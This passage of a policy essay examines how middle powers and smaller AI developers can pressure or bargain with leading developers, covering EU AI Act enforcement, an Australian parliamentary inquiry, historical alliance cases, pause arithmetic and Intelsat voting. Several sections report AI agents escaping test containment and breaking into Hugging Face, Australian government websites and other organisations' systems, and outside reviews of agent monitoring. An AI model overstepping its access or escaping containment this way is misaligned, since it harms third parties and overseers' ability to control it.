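Closing a market is a more familiar kind of pressure, and it affects the developer directly. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. They must all document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group.

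These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. Losing access to customers in 27 countries could cost much more.

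The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, they write down how they will manage severe risks, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and tell the office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published that August. A company that refuses the code still has to obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way.

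It is hard to tell how much the code changed these companies' safety choices, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had their own safety policies. It is easier to test whether a European rule changes a model everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about this. One view is that a developer can sell the same model in every country and give the full documentation only to its European customers. Europe's data protection law was different, because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries.

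On the other view, signatories will follow the code worldwide because its safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. This seems more plausible for testing than for paperwork, since a developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities has the results for all its customers. But if testing takes too long, the company can release the model outside Europe first. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold a model that handled images as well as text from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

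### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

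On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

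The Commission had the replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law, and it had not fined anyone.

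Any case would depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official argued that the Act does not apply during a test but does apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission could also argue that a developer has to manage the risks of its internal research. If a court rejected both arguments, the EU could still control what companies sell in Europe, but it would have little power over the research and testing stage, when these accidents happened.

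The EU's rules have forced two leading developers to answer questions they might otherwise have avoided. Nobody has yet linked those questions to a longer test or a delayed release.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most other middle powers could not do even this much. Schwab and colleagues looked for four kinds of rule in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. The rules concerned assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Their counts, which run to 30 July 2026, fall quickly as the test becomes stricter:

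| What the jurisdiction has | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Rules or guidance of at least three of the four kinds | 16 |
| All four kinds | 11 |
| More than one provision of every kind | 5 |
| A binding duty on developers to have models evaluated | 1 (the EU) |

Much of what the survey counted is guidance or strategy, which companies can ignore. Three-quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI, so a developer could dispute whether they apply to its model. The prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a government usually has to wait for someone to misuse a system before acting.

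Several of these states have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of those bodies can act on what they find. If one of them discovered that a model could help someone attack a power station, it could tell the developer and its own ministers, but it could not make the developer fix the problem.

Some governments may soon go further. A committee of British MPs has called for a regulator that could pause dangerous training and delay or ban a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties on developers that are among the most demanding in the survey. But a developer may well decide it can do without one medium-sized market.

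### A joint market condition

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries solve this by setting the same safety requirements for access to their markets. Their Project Syndicate commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), suggests this for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members. The requirements would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. The countries could also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents.

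Countries have more influence over a developer when they impose the same condition together. Suppose the required tests would cost a developer $1.8 billion in delays and staff, and each of five countries is worth $0.5 billion to it. If only one country required the tests, the developer would rather leave that country than pay for them. If all five did, refusing would cost it $2.5 billion, so it should comply. It should still comply if one country dropped out, since the other four are worth $2 billion. But if two dropped out, refusing would cost it only $1.5 billion, so it would refuse and no country would get the tests.

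A developer, or its host state, would therefore need to win over only two of the five. Leicht raises a similar objection. He argues that whenever a European rule seriously hinders a frontier developer, the company can call on the American government and use its own economic weight to get around it. Other governments know they may face retaliation, so they will be selective about which disputes they enter. In his view, rules of this kind worked best when mid-level officials could negotiate them without much public attention. AI now gets a great deal of attention, and he concludes that "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over."

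He also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents of AI regulation can call it a European import, and a middle power that uses its leverage for global safety has less left for its own economy. He would prefer these countries to focus on how people use AI within their borders and on defending themselves against its misuse.

Events so far partly support Leicht. The EU has delayed parts of the AI Act, and the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using technology laws to target American companies. There is a recent precedent for retaliation. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, and later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

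But the Commission imposed that fine despite repeated American warnings, and the United States sometimes backs down. In early 2026, Trump threatened to take Greenland and to put tariffs on countries that stood in his way. European leaders prepared trade measures in response, and he settled for a security agreement. *How to survive a predatory world order*, in the Hindustan Times, attributes his retreat both to those preparations and to a ferocious reaction in the financial markets. The article adds that middle powers have failed to stand up for themselves more often than they have succeeded.

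The incidents of summer 2026 also gave European officials a better argument than any Leicht considers. A rule about containing AI agents is easier to defend after some have escaped and attacked other companies. American authorities were investigating too, which makes it harder to present the issue as European hostility to American business. But Leicht's prediction is about rules that seriously burden developers, and requests for information burden them very little. Its first real test will come if the Commission tries to fine a leading developer or keep one of its models off the market.

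The proposal would also be hard to apply to models that nobody sells, because a government cannot easily stop people from downloading them. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, Chinese open-weight models already run in applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. If a joint condition made American models late or expensive, some customers would switch to these. The article also notes that India did not sign the September declaration on frontier AI, which committed its signatories to much less than a market condition would.

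A joint condition would have a better chance if it started with requirements that are easy to meet, such as prompt incident reports and a common set of tests, and took effect only after enough countries had passed it into law, so that each knew it was not acting alone. They would also need to agree in advance on how to help a member that the United States punished. Without such a promise, the poorest members would have to give in during a trade dispute that the richest could probably withstand.

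### What followed Hugging Face's disclosure

Telling the public requires much less sacrifice than closing a market, and a small company can do it as easily as a state. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them, and were apparently looking for something that would help them in the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found no effect on other customers' models or datasets.

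Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. Given this timing, Hugging Face's account probably helped OpenAI recognise what had happened, although OpenAI might eventually have worked it out from its own records.

OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood look for weaknesses in its monitoring of internal agents, and said it had fixed the important ones. It also paused some of its training. These are among the clearest changes in conduct in any of the AI cases so far, but how much the publicity contributed is less clear. Once OpenAI's managers knew that hundreds of their agents had attacked another company, they had strong reasons to act even if nobody outside had heard about it. Publicity probably made them act faster and accept outside reviewers, whom they could have kept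 out if the attack had stayed private.

Apparently because of the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and other simple openings. A mistake in setting up the tests had left the models connected to the internet. Hugging Face's disclosure may therefore have led a second developer to discover a fault, without Hugging Face asking it for anything.

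A company in this position can apply such pressure only after it has been harmed and has noticed the harm. It also has to be willing to admit that someone broke in, which could worry its customers.

### Australia's parliamentary inquiry

The Australian government did not notice when, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into three government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent reached some private files, but OpenAI said these did not include patients' records.

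OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its earlier activity, and told the government only in September. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it did so through a low-level public email inbox. The defence minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents the government later released to parliament.

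Parliament had already set up a joint inquiry into AI in August, before anyone in Australia knew of the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before it in early October. He apologised and admitted that the company's first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that he also said OpenAI had added monitoring that let staff stop training if a model misused the internet, and that the company would support a law requiring it to report such incidents.

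On 12 October the committee sent its early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, who would report their findings and any incidents. It also proposed that, as a condition of training frontier models in Australia, companies give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them. This would tie the safety demand to something the companies do not yet have. But it would work only if Australia offered a site that developers could not easily match elsewhere, because a developer that trained its models in Texas could ignore the condition.

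(The committee's independence is in some doubt. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter before it went out.)

Albanese's government had ordered a separate rapid review of the breach, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also announced mandatory standards for frontier developers and a new regulator with the power to evaluate models and impose penalties. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check how well the findings support them.

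The committee's final report made 46 recommendations, including embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that developers who train their models abroad might satisfy the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. They would then not have to repeat the same tests for Australia. The committee also wanted to stop regulators from using a company's own incident reports to penalise it, though regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide incidents, but a careless company could escape punishment if regulators found no other evidence.

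None of this was law by early December. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no existing Australian law, that the police had not opened an investigation, and that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

The changes at OpenAI have different origins, and the Australian inquiry can claim fewer of them than Hugging Face:

| Change at OpenAI | What probably led to it |
|---|---|
| Identifying and containing the agents, July | Hugging Face's disclosure, together with OpenAI's own records |
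| Outside review of its monitoring, July and August | The Hugging Face attack and the attention it drew |
| Discovering the Australian breach, August | OpenAI's review of its earlier activity, probably because of the Hugging Face attack |
| Monitoring that lets staff stop training | The attack and the later discoveries; Kwon described it to the inquiry as already in place |
| Apology and support for mandatory reporting in Australia, October | The public reaction to the breach, and the inquiry |

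The inquiry did make a senior executive explain the new monitoring in public, where politicians can hold the company to it. It may also have helped persuade the Australian government to make incident reporting a legal requirement. OpenAI has supported this, so it will find it awkward to oppose the bill later. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that, until a law passes, AI companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

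## Offers of support or restraint on conditions

A *conditional offer* is a promise of support or restraint that holds only if the dominant party does something in return. It differs from pressure, which threatens the dominant party with a loss if it refuses. A state could offer a developer land and electricity for a data centre if it tests each new model for 60 days. A rival developer could promise to slow its own training if the leader does the same.

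Governments often give support without conditions and hope the stronger party will listen to them later. Britain and Norway both did this with the United States after 2001 and later held official inquiries into the results.

### What British support changed before the Iraq war

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British prime minister Tony Blair promised to stand "shoulder to shoulder" with the United States. By the end of that year, President George W. Bush had decided to pursue regime change in Iraq. According to the July 2016 report of Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, Britain offered Bush a partnership, hoping to influence his decisions and prevent the United States from acting alone.

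Blair met Bush at Crawford, Texas, in April 2002. He proposed an ultimatum requiring Iraq to readmit United Nations weapons inspectors or face the consequences. He also said a successful policy would need international support, progress towards peace between Israel and the Palestinians, and a convincing plan for Iraq after the war.

Blair thought he was explaining how to win support abroad, but some of his senior ministers and advisers thought he had set conditions for British participation. On 19 July a Cabinet Office paper listed three conditions. Nine days later, as the Iraq Inquiry recounts, Blair sent Bush a note that began "I will be with you, whatever." In the rest of the note he discussed the difficulties and urged Bush to work through the UN, but he had already promised his support, which was the main thing he could have withheld.

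| Subject | What Britain wanted | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Disarm Iraq, peacefully if possible | Pursued regime change |
| The UN | An ultimatum through the Security Council | Agreed in September 2002 |
| Timing | More time to win support | Set the timetable itself |
| Second UN resolution | A vote before any invasion | Backed the attempt to help Blair, then would not wait |

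The British government saw the American decision to go to the UN as a major success for Blair. He probably did influence it, but Bush's secretary of state, Colin Powell, had also argued for it. When Chilcot published the report, he said that Blair "overestimated his ability to influence US decisions on Iraq" (Church Times).

Conditions might not have worked either. In March 2003, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said publicly that the United States could invade without British troops. France and Germany openly opposed the war but did not stop it. Blair's defenders can also argue that if he had threatened to stay out, he would have lost the access that helped bring Bush to the UN.

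Chilcot himself claimed only that the relationship was strong enough to survive honest disagreement and did not require unconditional support, according to The Nation's *The UK Issues a Devastating Critique of Tony Blair’s Support*. Britain had kept its troops out of the Vietnam War without losing the alliance. Blair might not have been able to prevent the invasion, but refusing to join it would probably have damaged the alliance less than he feared.

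### What Norway gained by being a good ally

Norway joined the war in Afghanistan in 2001. By 2014 it had spent about 20 billion kroner there, of which 11.5 billion went to the military and 8.4 billion to civilian programmes, according to News in English (2016).

*A Good Ally* (2016), the report of the Norwegian Commission on Afghanistan, led by former foreign minister Bjørn Tore Godal, judged Norway's involvement there against three aims: supporting the United States and keeping NATO relevant, helping to fight terrorism, and helping to build a stable Afghan state. It found that Norway achieved only the first. According to an extract published by the Norwegian government, Norway's military contribution had no effect on the overall course of the war, but its most important objective had been to maintain good relations with Washington.

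Norway's loyalty earned it the goodwill it wanted, but this is weak evidence about whether loyalty earns influence, because Norway hardly tried to use any. The commission found that Norway made some of its own choices about projects and troops but did not try to change how its larger allies approached the war.

Norway also kept that goodwill after refusing to join the invasion of Iraq, although the refusal disappointed the Bush administration, according to News in English. This supports Chilcot's view that an ally can sometimes say no. PRIO's *Nederlaget*, which summarises a second Norwegian inquiry covering 2015 to 2021, reports that Norway came closest to affecting events through peace diplomacy. The United States had plenty of soldiers, but Norway had contacts with the Taliban that most of its allies lacked.

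### Canada's conditions for staying in Kandahar

Canada attached conditions to its support in the same war. It had about 2,500 soldiers in Afghanistan, mostly in the dangerous southern province of Kandahar, and parliament had authorized the mission only until February 2009. Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister, asked a panel led by John Manley, a former Liberal deputy prime minister, what Canada should do next.

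In January 2008, the panel recommended that Canada stay only if allies sent a battle group of about 1,000 soldiers to Kandahar and the Canadian government obtained transport helicopters and surveillance drones. If either condition was not met by February 2009, the panel said, Canada should give notice that it would hand over responsibility for the province's security. In March, parliament extended the mission to 2011 on similar terms.

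| What the panel asked for | What arrived | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 more soldiers | An American battalion, in summer 2008 | The United States, after France offered troops for eastern Afghanistan |
| Transport helicopters | Six used Chinooks, around the end of 2008 | Canada bought them from the US Army |
| Surveillance drones | Herons, by early 2009 | Canada leased them |

The allies therefore had to supply only the soldiers, and the panel's other condition mainly influenced Canada's own government. Some extra troops might have come even without Canada's demand. A week before the panel reported, the United States had announced that it would send about 3,200 more Marines to Afghanistan, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, wanted closer relations with NATO. But the demand probably explains why an American battalion went to Kandahar in particular.

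Canada's threat to leave was believable because the mandate would expire unless parliament renewed it. The panel also asked for a specific number of soldiers by a set date, so everyone could see whether they had arrived. It did not ask the United States to change its strategy in Afghanistan, and there is little sign that Canada's offer affected that strategy. Similarly, a state that makes a developer an offer could find it easier to get 60 days of testing than a change in how the developer builds AI.

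### Helping the United States in return for AI access

The exchange of chips for AI access that Forethought discusses is part of a broader plan in which democratic middle powers would help the United States compete with China. Besides chips, they could offer to host data centres, invest heavily in the developers, and support American foreign policy. In return, they would want lasting access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces.

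Some of this help is easy to make conditional. A contract for a data centre can guarantee the host country access to the developer's models, and the country can stop supplying the site if the developer withholds that access. Diplomatic and military support is harder to take back, as Blair found. Middle powers would do better to give it in stages, with each stage depending on the access they have received so far.

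They would also need a promise from the American government, because a developer alone cannot guarantee access. The export-control directive of June 2026 made Anthropic suspend two models even for customers in allied countries.

Forethought suggests responding to a broken promise by turning to China, if necessary by selling it chips and chip-making equipment instead. It admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces for their defence, so Washington might not believe they would do it. An alternative that is worse than the existing deal gives a party little leverage, as in the earlier bargaining example.

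Guaranteed access could also mean that a country receives a dangerous model sooner. Forethought suggests that middle powers demand a slowdown if the United States is heading for global dominance, but expects that the United States may refuse. The middle powers could then demand that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help attack them. This would be very hard to verify, because the American government might retrain or replace the system.

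A smaller demand, such as receiving dangerous-capability test results 30 days before each release, would be closer to what Canada asked for. Forethought warns that middle powers will lose leverage as the United States pulls further ahead, so they should ask while it still needs their help.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Developers can also offer each other restraint. A leader that slows down for safety may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that the companies treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. A rival's promise to slow down too could provide that assurance.

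How much the promise is worth depends on the leader's lead, the length of the delay and the rival's pace:

lead after the delay = lead before it − (rival's pace × length of the delay)

Suppose the leader is four months ahead and stops for six months to work on safety. If a rival keeps working at full pace, the leader ends up two months behind. If the rival slows to half pace, it makes three months of progress, and the leader is still a month ahead. The two would finish level if the rival worked at two-thirds of its normal pace, so a promise to slow to 80% would not be enough to keep the leader ahead.

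This assumes the leader makes no progress during the delay. If it kept working at a quarter of its normal pace, it would gain 1.5 months and finish only half a month behind a rival working at full pace.

With several rivals, the leader has to consider each one. Here, it again stops for six months:

| Rival | Position before | After six months at full pace | After six months at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
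| A | 4 months behind | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| B | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind |
| C | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |

C's promise to slow down does not affect whether the leader keeps first place, because C could not overtake the leader during the delay. A's promise could affect this, but only if B slows down too. If B refuses, the leader loses first place anyway and has little reason to accept A's offer.

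C's promise to slow down may still have some value, because the leader could lose sales if C went from twelve months behind to six and charged less. But a smaller developer generally has little to gain from such an offer unless it is close to the frontier or the leader plans a very long delay.

David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, told NPR that its model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. On that estimate, the institute would draw level during a six-month halt, so its promise would just begin to matter. During a six-week halt it would still be about four and a half months behind. (This is the institute's view of its own model, and outsiders might put it further back.)

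Even the competitive positions of better-known companies are uncertain. In the forum thread *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one commenter doubted that xAI was a near rival, because it was selling much of its computing power to Anthropic. A leader that wrongly counts xAI as a near rival might reject a useful offer from OpenAI because xAI has not made one too.

### Promises that depended on rivals

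Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause in cases where it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

The change makes sense, since a developer without a lead falls behind as soon as it stops. But it also means that the promise no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to rush. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a developer with a lead could seldom pause for long under this condition.

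A near rival could make the promise more useful by slowing down, since Anthropic's lead would then last longer. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether the lead was significant. The rival would therefore give up some progress without knowing what it would get in return.

Anthropic has sometimes gone further than its policy required. According to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. *Same Song, New Ticker* is scathing about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did too, and predicts that Anthropic will never have to keep it because one rival will always refuse. That seems likely, and the condition was also stricter than necessary, since rivals far behind did not need to agree.

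OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (which the charter defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

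OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a leading project and help it could be one of the most valuable offers a rival can make. If OpenAI were the only near rival and stopped completely, a leader four months ahead could delay for any length of time without losing any of its lead. The promise also gives other developers a reason to be careful, because OpenAI would help only a project it considered safe. However, OpenAI would decide which project qualified, and it would have to admit that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy. If several developers were equally advanced, it might not be clear which one to help.

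OpenAI has not announced that any competitor meets these conditions. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how quickly frontier AI improved each year. Its latest essay on the subject, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), does not mention the promise to assist, and argues that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on common standards. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the 2018 promise, and a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

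### The pauses of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In the November essay, the company wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it did not say whether the pause had ended.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month and new versions of two other models in November. Those releases don't prove that Anthropic kept training at full pace, because a company can release a model it trained earlier. OpenAI had the same difficulty and complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards.

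Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI published its essay. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

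Anthropic has moved dozens of researchers to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is continuing smaller research projects. It will therefore probably lose less than six weeks of progress.

A developer with a modest lead of three months could delay for six full weeks and still be a month and a half ahead of a rival at full pace, without needing a promise from anyone. This may be why Anthropic attached no condition to the delay.

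TechTrenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check how much it changed. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing on 26 October. TechTrenches believes the delay is real, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before both the Paris Call of 9 November and OpenAI's essay, so neither can have caused it. OpenAI's September pause could have made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

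Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research, and it wants American law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. A law would also bind rivals that refuse to wait voluntarily, at least American ones.

Amodei (2026) thinks restraint can spread even without a law or a bargain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies then became much more interested in those practices. Restraint could plausibly spread this way when a practice helps with hiring, but less so when it is a long delay that makes a company lose its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz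 (2026) also objects that a company racing to set an example encourages others to race.

OpenAI's essay is not a clear example of this effect, because OpenAI was not simply responding to Amodei. The essay calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits the previous week, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

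The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and a rival would need these details before agreeing to it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Pachocki has acknowledged that developers calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Embedded evaluators could at least confirm when a company had stopped and restarted training.

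### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Smaller developers worry that a slowdown would keep them permanently behind. If every company halved its pace, a developer six months behind would stay six months behind, and customers would have less reason to wait for it to catch up. Bellamy told NPR that whoever had the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market.

Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, made a similar objection to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown", according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. He said it would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already had the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller companies could have to choose between selling themselves to a leading one and going out of business.

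Anthropic's competitors have some reason to be suspicious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents it as an advantage that a coordinated slowdown would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competitors could fairly reply that they want to reduce Anthropic's commercial advantage.

But the objection is much stronger against a general freeze than against a capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei's September essay favoured checkpoints, where a developer whose model had reached a certain level would need evidence of safety before continuing. The leader would reach a checkpoint first. If producing the evidence took six months, a company six months behind could reach the same level in the meantime. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would likewise have exempted companies below a high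 threshold from licences and audits.

Smaller developers would eventually face the same checks, with less money to pay for them. They could reasonably make their support for a pacing law depend on help with the cost, such as publicly funded testing and free access to the leaders' safety tools. Frosst objected to a private arrangement, which does not rule out such a bargain over a public one. The leaders might want Cohere's support because its opposition makes it easier for critics to call the law self-serving.

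Perplexity, an AI search company, told NPR that people should be sceptical when a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. In a reply reported by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. Public debate makes capture harder, but companies can still shape the technical details, and a testing rule that most voters never notice could harm a small developer.

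### Whether China would accept second place

China could raise the same objection as Cohere. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development if China refuses a mutual slowdown.

The threat would leave China worse off without a deal. That might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that they need to become independent of American technology as soon as possible. Middle powers and small developers have no comparable threat, except perhaps the few countries that supply chip-making equipment.

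Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, prefers a negotiated freeze, arguing that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them all. This assumes that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI enough to accept their present position. Amodei, who is more cautious, wants any agreement to be either fully verifiable or limited enough that secret cheating could not threaten a country's military survival.

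Another reply is that the United States could slow down without an agreement, because Chinese developers would slow down too. They save time by learning from American models, partly through *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them about seven months behind the United States and estimates they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from it, which would lower their pace in the formula without any promise from them.

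The estimate rests on limited evidence about how much distillation helps. It also applies better to delayed releases than to delayed training, because a leader can keep improving its models privately while it holds back a release, but delaying training also slows its own progress. ChinaTalk expects limits on training to reduce the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it.

Withholding American models may also slow Chinese developers less than ChinaTalk's estimate implies, because they may already be learning less from those models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new protections have cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99%.

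A capability threshold would give China a better reason to agree than an equal slowdown would, because Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited. An American government would find it hard to accept for the same reason. Trump already says China is the only one happy about calls for a slowdown. Negotiators would have to find a threshold high enough for the United States to keep some of its lead for now, and a waiting period long enough for China to believe it could close the gap.

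## When the dominant party is a firm

The American government was the dominant party in most of the historical cases so far. Leading AI developers are companies, which depend on investors, lose staff to competitors and have to obey a host state. Smaller parties may therefore have to approach them differently. The best historical test is Intelsat, a coalition of states in which an American company held most of the votes.

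### Comsat's votes in Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted to build a single global system. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a mandate to build that system together with other countries. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, forming a consortium that became known as Intelsat. Each country chose a government body or a company to invest in it, and Comsat invested for the United States.

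Each investor had votes in proportion to its stake. The founders set the first stakes by estimating how much each country would use the system, and the United States made the most international telephone calls. UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the original figures:

| Investor's country | Votes out of 100 |
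|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Twelve others together | 9.9 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so Comsat could make them alone. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and the larger contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so Comsat also needed some European support. The other members could not pass anything without Comsat, because together they had only 39 votes.

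If the members could not agree within 60 days, the requirement for some of these matters fell to 8.5 votes beyond Comsat's own. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, while Britain was just short with 8.4. The Europeans could therefore delay a satellite launch for two months but could not stop one that those three countries supported.

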